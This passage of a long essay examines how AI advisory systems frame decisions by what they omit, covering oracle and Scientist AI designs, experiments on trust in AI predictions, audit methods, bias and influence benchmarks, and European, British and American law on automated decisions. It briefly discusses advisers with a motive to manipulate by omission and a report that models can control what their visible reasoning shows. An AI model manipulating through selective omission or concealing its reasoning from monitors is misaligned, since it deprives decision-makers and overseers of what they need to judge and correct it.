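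A related design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry, for instance by making the oracle choose from a short list that people have already checked. An oracle that can reply only "Plan One" or "Plan Two" can do little to manipulate anyone, but it also cannot suggest converting the depot. The person who writes the list decides which options the council hears about.

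### Bengio's Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data and judge how probable each one is. The other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities instead of confident statements. When several theories fit the data, its answers would reflect their disagreement.

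Developers train ordinary chatbots to imitate what people write and then to give answers that people rate highly. A Scientist AI would instead treat a person's statement as something to explain, and the explanation might be that the person is mistaken or lying. For any given question, data and set of theories, there is only one correct probability, so the system would have no room to choose between equally good answers to serve a hidden purpose.

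Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. He said at the time that its first task was to show that the method works, so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay for a version as large as the leading models. One planned use is as a safety check on AI agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and software would block the action if the probability exceeded a threshold. People would still have to define harm and set the threshold. For example, a check that counted only deaths and financial losses would not block an action for destroying habitat.

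### What accuracy leaves open

These designs address a real danger, because a capable adviser with a motive to manipulate could deliberately leave things out, and that would be much harder to detect than omissions caused by a carelessly written template. But removing the motive doesn't determine which consequences the adviser includes.

Besides rainwater, building on the depot site would affect school places, parking, noise, the view from the next street and the bats in the roof. Suppose a perfectly honest oracle can forecast 40 consequences of Plan One, but the page has room for only four. It could produce 91,390 different pages, none with a false figure. Rewarding it for accuracy would not favor any one of these pages over the others.

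The council could ask the oracle which four consequences matter most, but somebody would have to define "matter" before the software could score the answer. If councillors rate the pages, training will favour whatever they like to read. If the best page is the one most likely to change their votes, the oracle has an incentive to be as influential as possible. A better definition might be the four consequences that people will most wish they had known about five years later. A counterfactual oracle could in principle learn to predict this, because the council could hide some pages and survey people afterwards. But councillors would report different regrets from people in Mill Lane, and the oracle cannot settle whom to ask.

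Much of the framing power therefore passes to whoever writes the question and the scoring rule. This may well be an improvement, since a written rule is easier to read and dispute than a model's tendencies. But if the question or rule is biased, an honest system can produce a biased selection by following it exactly.

Lazar argues that people who exercise power must have the authority to do so and follow proper procedures, as well as serve a good purpose. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google designed the system that contact-tracing apps needed to work properly on most phones. They chose a version that protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but argues that the decision belonged to public health authorities. By the same reasoning, a software company should not choose the four headings for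 every council in the country, even if it chooses them well.

### When a forecast changes what people do

A forecast can also influence people without recommending anything. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments with 1,305 participants, adapted from a philosophical puzzle known as Newcomb's paradox. Each participant saw two boxes. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B.

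Participants learned that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the system had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. They did not know the prediction, but they knew they could not change the contents. Taking both boxes therefore always paid $1 more. Leaving Box A makes sense only to someone who treats their choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. Some philosophers defend that reasoning, and Naito and Shirado don't call it irrational.

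In the paid versions, the comparison group heard that a random device had filled Box B. Another study used imagined situations with a similar structure, involving a job interview, a coupon for mobile data and an application on a freelancing site. These are the shares of choices that gave up the guaranteed reward:

| | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction | Random device or no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
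| Paid task, first study | 41.0% | Not tested | 26.0% |
| Paid task, second study | 45.0% | Not tested | 15.3% |
| Imagined situations | 26.7% | 36.6% | 10.6% |

In the second study, the share was 42.0 per cent among people who first exchanged a few messages with a chatbot, so talking to the system made little difference. Each person who left Box A behind lost a dollar, which was a quarter of the available money if Box B was full and all of it if Box B was empty.

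Belief in the AI's accuracy explains only part of this. Participants in the second study thought its predictions were right about 62 per cent of the time. Even for someone who treats their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, taking only Box B earns more on average only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 62 per cent, Box B alone would be worth $1.86 on average and both boxes $2.14. People who took only Box B also rated the AI's accuracy about the same as people who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that some people feel bound to act as they had expected to, which is possible, but these results don't establish it.

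In the final study, participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. Fewer and fewer of them took only Box B, though 30.6 per cent still did in the last round. For the other half, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and their behaviour stayed about the same. Across both groups, the accuracy of the predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although the system never changed.

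Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people learned from the empty boxes that taking both paid better. Either way, anyone who looked only at the accuracy figures would conclude that the system was improving. Similarly, a forecast that a shopping street will decline could look accurate because shopkeepers read it and leave.

The experiments used small sums and invented situations, so they cannot show how strongly a forecast would affect a career or a town. The effect is not unique to AI, and it was somewhat larger for human experts. A counterfactual oracle would have no incentive to exploit this effect, but people would still react to its forecasts.

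In these experiments, Naito and Shirado wrote the instructions, decided what went into the boxes and told participants that an AI had predicted their choices, though no AI had. Participants who gave up a dollar were responding to a machine with no aims, and the researchers could have removed its influence by changing a sentence in the instructions.

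## How can anyone audit what was left out?

Naito and Shirado could measure the effect of telling people that an AI had predicted their choice, because they wrote the instructions and gave a comparison group a different version. An auditor of an advisory system usually starts with finished answers and must work out what they omit. Political scientists argued for more than a decade about whether anyone can study an absence.

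### The dispute over nondecisions

Bachrach and Baratz's critics asked how a researcher could show that power had stopped something from happening. Polsby thought Dahl's New Haven method was good enough, arguing that it had a reasonable chance of capturing any goal that people in a community explicitly pursue (quoted in Debnam 1975, *Nondecisions and Power*). That would include the goals of a Mill Lane resident who writes to the council, but not those of one who has given up writing.

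Raymond Wolfinger raised more practical objections in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971). He argued that research on nondecisions needs data that are hard or impossible to get, and that even the available data don't support sensible conclusions about who has power. He also thought Bachrach and Baratz used the word too broadly for it to be useful. In their 1970 study of anti-poverty policy in Baltimore, they counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. If both are evidence for the theory, it is hard to see what would be evidence against it.

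Debnam objected that the concept confuses covert control, where somebody keeps an issue out, with a general bias in how a community works, which may not be anyone's doing. He also thought that ordinary research on decisions could do everything the concept was meant to do. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), Bachrach and Baratz accused him of contradicting himself. He had said that researchers could observe acts of covert control by studying decisions, but he had also called them nonevents that nobody can observe.

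That may be a fair criticism, but it doesn't tell a researcher what to do. Their more useful answer was to look for grievances. Lukes quotes their view that even a complaint that never entered politics is observable "in its aborted form", or nearly so, to an investigator who looks for it. By 1975 they suspected that their idea of people's interests was too narrow for cases where nobody complains. An auditor of AI answers will often face such a case, because people can't complain about a line missing from a page they have never seen, even if, like those on Mill Lane, they may complain about their cellars.

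### Inferring a nondecision from two cities

Crenson looked for what was left out by comparing places. Gary and East Chicago had equally dirty air and similar populations, so he could look elsewhere for the cause of Gary's 13-year delay in passing a clean-air law. US Steel dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party when it passed its law. He also had evidence that local politicians knew US Steel's reputation and anticipated its reaction, which is how the company could have delayed the issue without doing anything.

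Crenson's interviews in 51 cities helped him separate the two explanations, and the results were more complicated than the story of Gary suggests. Strong political parties tended to keep pollution off the agenda, but they made it more likely to be raised in cities where industry had a reputation for power. Crenson thought parties in those cities raised the issue to bargain for industry's support. He also found that cities preoccupied with business development tended to ignore dirty air.

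Bachrach and Baratz called the study "first-rate". Debnam admired its ingenuity but objected that it had reduced the 51 cities to little more than statistics and so was no longer about any actual community. His objection matters if the aim is to understand Gary, but much less for an audit, because an auditor is looking for a pattern across many cases.

Lukes points out that Crenson had an unusually easy case. Hardly anyone disputes that people would rather not breathe polluted air, at least if they can keep their jobs, and similar people in other cities had acted. With most omissions, it is less obvious what people would have done if they had known. Some councillors would have voted for Plan One even if they had seen a rainwater estimate.

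### An audit in four steps

The second of four steps in a reasonable audit is a paired rerun, in which the auditor asks the same software system the same question twice with one feature changed. This is close to rerunning Gary's history without US Steel, which Crenson could not do.

| Step | What it can find | What it misses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| List what ought to appear | Expected items that are absent | Anything the list's authors did not think of | The system's answers |
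| Run paired reruns | What makes an item appear or disappear | Items missing from every version | The same model version, prompts and settings |
| Compare with independent sources | Items absent from both the answer and the list | Gaps that the sources share | Original documents and outside records |
| Randomise what users see | Whether an omission changes decisions | Omissions that nobody has found yet | Control of the display, and logs of decisions |

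The auditors should write the list before they read any answers, because otherwise they will tend to list what the system mentions. For the depot, the list might include drainage, school places, parking, noise and the option of converting the building. They should also record who wrote the list, whom they consulted and how serious it would be to omit each item, since leaving out parking is less serious than leaving out flooding.

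The list shows that drainage is missing, but not why. Suppose an auditor gives the depot system four versions of the council's request, 40 times each, and counts how many answers mention drainage. The results are invented:

| Version of the request | Answers mentioning drainage, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| The original, with the council's four headings | 0 |
| No headings | 14 |
| No headings, and the depot is on flat ground | 13 |
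| No headings, and the request mentions cellars below the depot | 39 |

The headings were keeping drainage out, because it appeared in about a third of the answers once they were removed. The model can evidently discuss drainage, since mentioning cellars nearly always prompted it. But it doesn't seem to have inferred the risk from the hill, because drainage came up about as often when the ground was flat. The hill may still have had a small effect, since a test with 40 answers per version could easily miss a difference of less than about 20 percentage points. The council can add a fifth heading itself, but it should report the model's apparent failure to infer the risk to the developer.

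The repeats are necessary because a model's answers vary. If the auditor had asked only once without the headings and once on flat ground, drainage could easily have appeared in one answer and not the other by chance.

Reruns can also separate the two things that Debnam accused Bachrach and Baratz of confusing. If an item disappears only when the system's standing instructions are in place, someone's instruction kept it out, intentionally or not. If it is missing even without them, the model's training is the more likely cause. To make this comparison, the auditor needs to see the instructions, and the Home Office has not published them for its asylum summaries. The auditor also needs access to the model, and nobody can rerun a question on a version the supplier has retired.

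Good logs make it possible for an auditor to rerun a case. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a decision-support system that records which version of a policy it applied, what evidence it used and when. It also lists the evidence needed for each type of question and can send a case to a person if some is missing. In a trial on 600 invented tasks, the version built for auditing kept complete records, but its decisions matched the reference answers only 53.8 per cent of the time. The system ran on a small model, and a single expert had written the reference answers, so some of the mismatches may be the expert's mistakes. Even so, a complete log is evidence of how a system reached its answer and doesn't establish that the answer was good.

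A model's visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to why it left something out. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what that reasoning shows when asked to.

The third step is meant to catch what the people who wrote the list missed. For the depot, an auditor could go through insurance claims, letters to the council and residents' planning objections to earlier schemes. For an asylum summary, the obvious source is the full transcript. This step needs the least cooperation from the supplier. Eticas was able to interview women who had been through VioGén for its external audit, even though the government would not give it access to the algorithm. But these sources can omit the same information as the system.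 If the council never recorded complaints made by telephone, the cellars will be missing from its files as well as from the system's page.

None of this shows that an omission changed anything. To find out, a council could give all its planning officers the usual page and add a flood estimate for a random half of the cases. Adding a line is easier to defend than removing one, because nobody gets less information than before. But the trial would need nearly 400 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 50 to 60 per cent. A national asylum office could run a similar trial in days, but a council with one depot would never have enough cases.

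If a trial is impossible, an auditor may be able to learn from an outage. Lukes suggests watching how people behave when an apparatus of power relaxes or disappears, citing the Czechs in 1968. If an office's advisory system fails for a week, the auditor can compare that week's decisions with those from the weeks before and after. The comparison is weak because staff may postpone difficult cases until the system is back.

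### How many answers should an auditor check?

An audit that takes all four steps can still miss serious omissions if it checks too few answers. Suppose an office produces 10,000 summaries and 100 of them, or 1 per cent, contain a serious omission. If someone checks 30 at random, the chance of finding no serious omission is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. The office could then truthfully report that its checks had found none.

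| Summaries checked | Chance of finding no serious omission |
|---|---|
| 30 at random | 74% |
| 30 at random, by readers who notice half of the omissions | 86% |
| 203 at random | 13% |
| 299 at random | 5% |
| 30 from a group of 500 that contains all 100 omissions | 0.1% |

Thirty summaries are 0.3 per cent of the total, the same share that Open Rights Group estimated the Home Office had checked. But the number checked matters much more than the share. The Home Office checked 203 summaries, probably enough to find at least one omission at this rate if its specialists had been looking for omissions. They would still have learned little about how common omissions were.

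Finding no serious omissions in 30 random checks also rules out less than people might expect. If 950 of the 10,000 summaries (9.5 per cent) had a serious omission, 30 random checks would still find none about one time in 20.

The last row of the table shows why paired reruns are worth doing before sampling. If they show that the system tends to drop facts about relatives, for example, the auditor can check the files in which a relative matters. Thirty checks chosen this way can be slightly more likely to find an omission than 299 random ones. The auditor should still check some files at random, because reruns reveal only the patterns someone thought to test.

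### Tests of coverage

Several research groups have already built parts of such an audit. (None of their tests concerns "omission bias", which is psychologists' term for a preference for inaction.)

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a test of its own models. The test used roughly 500 prompts, covering about 100 topics with each topic worded from five political positions, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*. This is a paired rerun that varies the user's slant. A language model then graded the answers for five kinds of bias. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists them as dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side of an ambiguous topic more favourably, and refusing political questions without good reason.

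Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than earlier models, and that one-sided coverage was among the three most common forms of bias when it did occur. That form is the closest to omission, so this is some evidence that selection is a larger problem than outright refusal.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of real-world responses show signs of political bias. Most people ask chatbots about recipes, code or homework, so the share would be small however the model handled politics.

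A commentary on the website of the National Education Policy Center, an American research centre, criticises the design. It argues that a slanted question is a different question, so the same answer may not suit both versions. It also objects to treating coverage of both sides as unbiased, since some questions, such as whether the earth is flat, don't need both sides. The second objection is right, but it applies to settled facts more than to most of what a council or a parliament decides. The commentary also mocks the use of a language model as the grader. This use raises a more serious problem for an audit of omissions, because if a model has never learned that a small local party exists, a grader with similar training is unlikely to detect that the party is missing.

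The refusal score is the test's closest measure of what a model leaves out, but it captures only refusals, which users can already see. The Dutch test of voting advice came closer to measuring omissions by counting how often chatbots named each party. This was possible because an election has an official list of everyone who is standing, and few other decisions have a list like that.

### Tests of influence

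A different kind of test measures how a system affects the people who use it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examines whether chatbots move people's opinions in the same direction as careful discussion would. Its standard is the deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

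The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls in the United States, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and AI chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the subjects with their model, and the rest talked to it about travel. After the discussion, people's answers to questions about American politics had changed by an average of 0.94 points on an 11-point scale, and answers to questions about chatbots had changed by 1.30 points.

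Proposals that gained support in the polls generally gained support in the chats too. People who had talked about travel showed no similar shifts, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused them. But the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points in the polls and stayed about the same in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a group of people who disagree with them would, though they did not test this.

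A match with the polls is only mildly reassuring in an audit of omissions. The result is an average tendency over 65 proposals, so a model could leave out the decisive fact about one of them without changing the average much. If the model and the briefing papers omit the same drawback, they may well shift people's opinions in the same direction. A mismatch is more useful because the auditor can start reading there. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large mismatches one at a time, and say that those which benefit the model's developer would be especially worrying.

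The six models in the experiment also showed no significant overall difference in how they moved opinion. That should worry anyone who plans to use a second chatbot as the independent source in an audit, because two models with similar effects may well leave out similar things. The experiment did not examine what they left out, however.

Performative power doesn't need an agreed standard of good influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed it as a way to measure the power of digital platforms without first having to define the market they compete in. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its system:

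*P* = max over *f* of (1/*n*) × Σ *E*[dist(*z*(*u*), *z′*(*u*))]

Here *f* is a change the firm could make, such as a new ranking, and *n* is the number of users. For each user *u*, *z* is what they do now and *z′* is what they would do after the change. "Dist" measures how far apart *z* and *z′* are, *E* averages over chance, and Σ adds up the results for all users.

An auditor can't test every possible change, but testing one is enough to set a minimum for *P*, because *P* is the largest effect of any change. Suppose planning officers approve 60 per cent of applications with the usual page, and 48 per cent when the page includes a flood estimate. The extra line then changed at least 12 per cent of decisions, and possibly more if some officers moved the other way, so the system's performative power over approvals is at least 0.12. The auditor does not need to know how the system works or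 what its supplier wants. If a change has no effect, that doesn't show the system lacks power, because a different change might have one.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) applied this to online search, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged the search results of people who had installed it, and analysed tens of thousands of clicks. The extension worked on searches people were making anyway, unlike Epstein and Robertson's mock search engine. A later revision of *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that consistently moving a result down could distort traffic at the first position by as much as 66 per cent. It calls this a conservative minimum, and suggests that competition authorities could use such figures in cases like the European Commission's against Google over its shopping service.

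The method is promising for auditors because the researchers did not need Google's cooperation. A similar extension could add a consideration to some of a chatbot's answers and record what users ask next. But a click is minor compared with a vote or a refusal of asylum, and people who install a research extension may not be typical. Performative power also measures what a firm could do, not what it has done, so a supplier might be able to change many decisions without having left out anything important so far.

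### Who writes the list?

Anyone who lists what ought to appear also selects some considerations and leaves out others, just as the system under audit does. Wolfinger found this problem in a book by Bachrach and Baratz, who developed the best-known theory of exclusion. Its appendix on the key actors in Baltimore's anti-poverty politics does not consider trade unions, civil rights groups or neighbourhood organisations, and does not explain why. Deliberative polls have the same weakness, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, because experts choose what goes into the briefing papers.

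Audits can still be useful, because a written list can be corrected and an auditor can use several. Suppose the council's finance officers, a group of drainage engineers and the residents of Mill Lane each list ten things that a page about the depot should cover. The system's page covers six of the officers' items, three of the engineers' and one of the residents'. Reporting these scores separately shows whose concerns the page leaves out, whereas the average of 33 per cent would be the same if the page served all three groups equally badly.

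Combining scores can mislead even more when the auditor has to choose their weights. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compared 13 methods on an index that combined several measures of quality, and recalculated it with 286 sets of weights. A simple keyword search ranked first with about a third of those sets, although its decisions were the least accurate of the 13 methods. The researchers concluded that nobody should use the index as the main measure of whether a system is correct.

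Publishing where the groups disagree also shows where they agree. In a study described by Harrison (2025), Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors asked Americans to judge how popular models discussed contentious topics, and both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias. If only Republicans had perceived it, a developer could have attributed their judgment to their politics. Likewise, if the finance officers and the residents both list drainage, the council has little excuse for leaving it off the page. If only the residents list it, the auditor should report that too, because the residents may know something the officers don't.

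More lists also mean more items than any page can cover. An auditor who only counts what is missing will favour the longest answer, even though a busy councillor may overlook the flood estimate on page nine. It would be fairer to fix the length and check whether each item included matters more than what was left out. The groups will disagree about that too, but those disagreements will be about priorities, which it is the councillors' job to settle.

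The people who will live with a decision are the most likely to list what an expert would miss, but those who turn up to a meeting may not represent their neighbours, and some will exaggerate a risk to stop the building work. Nobody lives in the 180 flats yet, so a list from the depot's neighbours alone would probably include parking and noise but not what a home there would mean to a family. The auditors would have to ask people on the council's housing waiting list about that.

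## How can affected people contest the framing?

The residents of Mill Lane could tell an auditor what the depot page should cover, but that would not give them the right to make the council add it. Most laws on automated advice protect people who have received a decision about themselves, such as a loan refusal. Even in those cases, courts took years to settle whether an adviser that doesn't make the decision owes them an explanation.

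### When a score counts as a decision

In July 2018 a German woman applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent. The bank treated this as a high risk and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of her failing to pay anything. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method in broad terms, said the weights were a trade secret, and added that its customers made the decisions.

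Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. A German court hearing a woman's case asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a probability could count as such a decision.

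The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court thought the word broad enough to include a calculated probability. Software alone had produced the score. The score also affected the applicant significantly, because the German court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

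The court also considered the consequences of treating the score as only preparation for the bank's decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. Neither would be both obliged and able to give the applicant the explanation they had a right to. This part of the judgment is the most useful for advisory systems in general because it places the duty to explain on whoever made the choices that need explaining.

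The evidence that the bank relied on the score is weaker, because neither a high refusal rate nor a high acceptance rate shows what the bank would have done without it. But the bank holds most of the evidence on that point, so a rule requiring applicants to prove reliance would protect hardly anyone.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) welcomed the judgment but pointed out that the same score is a decision if one bank relies on it, but not if another treats it as one factor among many. This is awkward for SCHUFA, which has to inform people before it processes their data, when it cannot know how its customers will use the score. The article suggests the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a model, because it makes agencies disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how lenders use the scores.

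German courts then disagreed about how to prove reliance on the score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes lower courts that inferred it from SCHUFA's central place in the credit market. One of them, in Bayreuth, awarded an applicant 3,000 euros. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg dismissed similar claims because the applicants had not shown that the score determined the refusals they received.

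On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that if SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score was decisive. A customer who is refused a phone contract therefore does not have to show how the phone company weighed the score. But the court also set aside four rulings against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to Dresden, because the judges there had not properly checked whether anyone had used the scores for a decision with serious consequences (Bergmann 2026, *SCHUFA-Score*).

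People therefore have no general right to learn how SCHUFA weighs their data before a score has harmed them. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, objects that this turns a right to control one's data into a way to limit damage afterwards. She is right about the effect, but the ruling follows fairly naturally from the 2023 judgment. If a score becomes a decision only when someone relies on it, there is no decision to explain until then.

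### What an explanation has to contain

In a second European case, an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation given to her must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

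The agency does not have to hand over its algorithm. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's (CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*). Under the judgment, a formula alone would not be a sufficient explanation, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

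The woman who had applied for the 5,000-euro loan won her own case in Wiesbaden in late 2025, more than seven years after the refusal. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA must tell her which data it used, rank them by their influence on her score and explain how different data would change the score. The court ordered the data protection authority to enforce this but let the authority choose how. The court also allowed an appeal.

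An explanation like this helps an applicant find mistakes. If SCHUFA has recorded someone else's debt under her name, she will see it near the top of the ranking. The explanation is less useful for finding omissions, because the ranking leaves out factors the score didn't use. To find those, she needs the complete list of criteria. SCHUFA's new score, introduced in March 2026, uses twelve published criteria that don't include income or savings, so an applicant with a large salary can see from the list that it did not help her.

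### Laws on AI that only assists

The EU's AI Act is more lenient about preparatory work than the SCHUFA judgment. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are for sensitive uses it lists, such as assessing creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or asylum claims. Suppliers and users of these systems must meet requirements on data, record-keeping and human oversight. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

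A system qualifies for the exemption if it does any one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's finished assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The Act's preamble gives indexing, searching and processing text as examples of preparation. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal characteristics such as their reliability or economic situation. A credit-scoring system therefore remains high-risk. A tool that summarises asylum interviews may not profile anyone, so its supplier could argue that it is exempt. The supplier makes this assessment itself but must document it.

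The exemption is sensible for software that sorts files by date. But applying it to summaries assumes that preparation has little influence on the outcome, which still needs to be shown. Lee and colleagues' experiments on company reports give reason to doubt it. A regulator with similar evidence about caseworkers would have good grounds to reject the exemption.

Article 86 of the Act, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, lets someone who receives a seriously harmful decision ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the decision's main elements, even if a person took the decision. This right covers only high-risk systems, so it does not apply if the supplier successfully claims the exemption. It is also unlikely to matter much for some time, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses to December 2027, and those for AI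 in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to let companies automate a decision that a contract requires, even if a person could have made it. This would widen an exception without changing what counts as a decision, so the reasoning in SCHUFA would still hold. PPC Land noted that the change still needed legislative approval and would not apply for years.

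Britain has already changed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as automated if no human is meaningfully involved. Organisations may automate most significant decisions if they tell the person, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human review on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

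California's privacy regulator had a similar argument in public. An early draft of its rules covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces one. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply from January 2027. Still, the rules define human involvement unusually well. The person must know how to interpret the output, must review it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

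Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making takes the broader approach, covering technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in administrative decisions. Departments must assess a system's impact before using it and publish the result. They must also explain decisions to the people affected, in more detail where the impact is greater.

To show how the rules differ, the table applies each one to the same case, an AI summary that a caseworker reads before deciding someone's claim. Some of the rules would not apply to an asylum office for other reasons, so the table compares only how each rule treats AI assistance.

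| Rule | What brings a system under it | Would it cover the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | An automated output that someone draws strongly on | Doubtful, since the summary contains no verdict or score |
| EU AI Act | A listed use that materially influences decisions | Yes, unless the supplier can claim the exemption for preparation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No meaningful human involvement | No, if the caseworker properly considers the claim |
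| California's privacy rules | Replacing or substantially replacing a human decision | No, if the caseworker understands the summary, checks other evidence and can decide freely |
| Canada's directive | Assisting or replacing human judgment | Probably yes |

The British and Californian rules would work well against a caseworker who approves whatever the screen shows, but they would not cover the careful caseworker in the asylum example, whose involvement was meaningful even though the summary had shaped what she was looking for.

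### Which risks would a patient want to know about?

Medical law has dealt with omission for much longer, because a patient decides about her own body mostly from what her doctor chooses to tell her. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10 per cent risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck. Her obstetrician did not mention this, because she thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities.

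Before *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), British courts deciding whether a doctor should have disclosed a risk mainly asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have stayed silent. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court asked instead whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to the risk. A doctor must also mention a risk that she knows, or should know, would matter to this particular patient. Mrs Montgomery had expressed worries about the birth but had not asked about the specific risk at issue. The court thought it unrealistic to rely on patients to ask about risks they may not know exist. It also warned that a doctor does not fulfil her duty by bombarding the patient with technical detail.

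This test would suit advisory systems because it doesn't require completeness. The depot page could leave out the bats and the view from the next street, but it would have to include the rainwater if a reasonable person in the reader's position would care about it. It is harder to decide whose position to use. A patient lives with the decision they make, but here the councillors decide and Mill Lane gets the water. A test based on what councillors want to know might produce the same four headings the page already has. The test would have to be based on what a reasonable person affected by the plan would want the councillors to know.

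Under informed consent, the patient's view determines which risks a doctor must disclose, but patients have less control over which alternative treatments they hear about. A doctor must tell a patient about reasonable alternatives, but in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) the Supreme Court held that professional judgment determines which alternatives are reasonable. If a doctor considers four of ten possible treatments reasonable, and a responsible body of doctors would agree, she need not mention the other six. In the depot case, the same rule would let planners leave out conversion if respectable planners thought it a poor idea.

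Another question is who would be liable. A doctor owes a duty to her patient, but a software supplier may not know of the people its summary affects. Placing the duty on the public body that uses the system would be more practical, and that body could demand what it needs from the supplier by contract.

### What an environmental review has to include

American environmental law gives the public more say over which options are considered. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, a federal agency that plans a project with significant environmental effects must publish a statement of the reasonably foreseeable effects and a reasonable range of alternatives, including not going ahead. When the agency announces that it is preparing the statement, it must invite the public to comment on which alternatives and effects it should study, so critics can dispute the list before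 the agency analyzes it.

The law is a good comparison for framing power because it regulates what officials must consider but leaves the decision to them. An agency may, for example, study a cleaner alternative and then reject it.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025) tested how far the duty extends. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national network. The federal rail regulator produced a statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line. An appeals court found the statement inadequate, partly because the regulator had not sufficiently studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil in other states.

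The Supreme Court reversed this without dissent, though three of the eight justices relied on narrower grounds. The majority held that the regulator need not study the effects of other projects separate in time or place, and that courts should defer substantially to an agency's choices about scope and detail. Even a deficient statement does not necessarily invalidate an approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better one.

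Under the decision, an agency may still have to study effects far from the site if the project itself causes them. The majority gave the example of run-off into a river that harms fish many miles away. The rainwater from Plan One would fall into the same category. The agency would probably not have to study a housing scheme that would become profitable only because the council had built a road to the depot.

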